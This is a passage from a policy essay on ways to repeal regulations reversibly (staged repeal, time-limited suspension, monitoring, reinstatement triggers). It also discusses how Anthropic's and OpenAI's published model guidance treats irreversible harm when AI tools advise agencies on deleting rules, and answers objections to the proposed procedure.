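In a **staged repeal**, the agency removes a rule in steps and can stop between them. A fixed schedule, like the one Congress used to end airline fare controls, gives companies time to prepare but doesn't make each step depend on the results of the last. Molk and Rowell propose a more flexible design for federal flood insurance. The government could open the market to private competitors and gradually withdraw if they performed well. If they didn't, the public program would still exist and could take back their customers.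 However, private insurers might begin with the safest houses, which would make the early stages look better than the later ones.

A suspension with an end date makes officials decide again after they have seen some results. In 2009 the SEC let its enforcement director open formal investigations without the commissioners' approval for one year, then reviewed the results and made the change permanent. But once people rely on a suspension, officials may keep extending it, as they did with the DEA's telehealth waiver. In the solvent example, workshops that expected the rule to return might also leave their extractors on, which would protect workers but leave too few people exposed for the tests to be informative.

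Under **retained monitoring**, the agency drops the requirement but keeps measuring what the requirement controlled. Louisiana did this by counting helmet use each year after it relaxed its helmet law. Monitoring works badly if the data come from companies with a reason to report good news. In 2012 the US Patent and Trademark Office began auditing 500 trademark registrations whose owners had sworn they were still using the marks. According to Lee, just over half could not prove the use they had claimed. An agency that relies on companies' own air readings after a repeal should also make random checks.

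**Automatic reinstatement.** The agency decides in advance which measurement will bring the rule back. This is easier if the agency suspends the rule but leaves it in the code, because reinstating it then doesn't require a new rulemaking. The Transportation Department's 1984 rule on airbags and automatic seat belts had a similar trigger. It would have lapsed if states covering two thirds of the population had required seat belt use by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied states to pass such laws to avoid the rule. Seat belt laws save lives, so this wasn't a bad result, but it shows that the companies a trigger affects will try to influence what it measures.

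A trigger also has to measure something that can be detected early. In the solvent example, a trigger that waited for diagnosed illness would leave workers exposed for at least six years before it could operate. A trigger based on nerve tests or air readings would operate much sooner.

Wansley (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, proposes a softer trigger for tightening rules. When an agency issues a rule, it would also name a stricter one and commit to reconsidering if anyone, including a company, credibly showed that the stricter rule had become worthwhile. The review would be automatic and narrow, with the stricter rule as the starting proposal, but the agency could still reject it. Wansley's main example of the delay this could prevent is lead paint. Manufacturers were already phasing it out by the 1940s for reasons unrelated to health, but meaningful regulation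 began only in 1971.

A repeal could include the same kind of commitment and name the old rule as the alternative. Workers or their doctors could then start a review without first persuading a reluctant agency that the subject deserved attention. A later government could still remove the commitment, but it would have to do so publicly and give reasons.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

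*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists factors for them to consider when weighing a possible harm. One is the harm's severity, including "how reversible or irreversible it is". Others include how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly.

These principles cover advice as well as action, because Anthropic applies them to statements and to documents such as essays and summaries. But Anthropic treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that other people freely choose to do with Claude's help, and it holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody requested. When an agency requests an assessment and then makes its own decision, irreversibility still counts, but less than if Claude deleted the rule itself. Refusing to help isn't automatically the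 safe choice. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer relevant information, express no more confidence than it has, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. A model that followed these principles would mention a permanent harm even if the agency's form had no column for it.

OpenAI's guidance is more explicit about irreversibility, but it mostly concerns models' own actions. The *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Before taking a step they can't undo, models should consider saving a backup, doing a trial run and writing down how to reverse the result. The examples include deleting files and sending emails. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise links controlling side effects to settings where models act on their own. For advice, the 2025 document says more generally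 that a model may politely object to a request but should respect the user's final decision.

OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the new version is organized around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and another value, human agency, means helping people to understand and choose for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

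Advice could become hard to distinguish from action. A model that fills in a spreadsheet is giving advice, but if staff accept its recommendations by default, they may delete a rule nobody has really considered. Anthropic asks Claude to think of its responses as policies, because many people send it similar requests. By that reasoning, a slight bias toward deletion matters more when a model repeats it across 1,000 sections.

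Neither company's document governs the tool that HUD used, which ran mostly on Google's models. The documents also describe what developers intend, which is not evidence of how a model will behave. An agency that wants every assessment to cover permanent harm should require it in its own instructions and check the results.

### Objections

One objection is that the procedure makes guesses look like measurements. A figure of 160 cases, for example, rests on someone's judgment that the share of workshops switching off their extractors is as likely to be 25% as 75%. Lee argues that regulators should admit what they don't know and give a range where a single estimate would mislead. The procedure does this, but a range can also be wrong.

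The better defense is that an advisor can use the numbers to find which guesses affect the choice. In the solvent example, officials can disagree completely about whether the rule would ever return and still choose the same option. But if toxicologists could say only that the chance of harm was between 5% and 95%, the advisor should report that the evidence doesn't support any one recommendation.

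Critics of regulation may object, with some justification, that the procedure favors existing rules. An agency that must complete eight steps before repealing a rule, but none before keeping it, will keep more rules. Step 7 helps only if analysts take it as seriously as step 6. Agencies could also apply the procedure to new rules and to old ones that nobody has reviewed. Lee notes that 11 states already require agencies to include expiry dates in their rules, which forces officials to justify keeping them. The procedure doesn't always favor caution. In the solvent example, it supports lifting the rule for two years, and it would support immediate repeal if the chance of harm were below 9%.

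People with money at stake will also try to influence the estimates. Lee describes research by Wendy Wagner showing that American law does little to stop companies from sending an agency so many technical comments that only well-funded insiders can follow the argument. An AI advisor can read every comment, but its estimates will still favor whoever submits the most if it treats more evidence as stronger evidence.

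Using the same estimate for both savings and harm makes manipulation harder. If the workshops' trade association claims that almost everyone would keep the extractors running, the predicted harm falls, but so do the predicted savings. To claim both large savings and little harm, the association would have to argue that the solvent is safe, which toxicologists can check. The agency should also publish the calculation so that opponents can substitute their own figures.

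Lee also suggests checking how share prices react when an agency proposes a rule, because investors lose money if they misjudge its effects. This could test claims about costs to large companies. It would be little use for judging the effects on small workshops, which have no traded shares, and no use for judging the effects on workers' nerves.

The last objection is that no formula should decide how much money justifies one person's permanent injury. This is correct, so the advisor reports savings and cases separately before combining them. The $800,000 figure is a value judgment, as is the decision to add up gains and losses that fall on different people. Two officials could accept every estimate in the example and still disagree about whether it is fair for the workshops to keep the savings while the workers bear the risk. The advisor can show them where their disagreement changes the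 decision, but a named official should choose the figure, sign the decision and answer for it in public.
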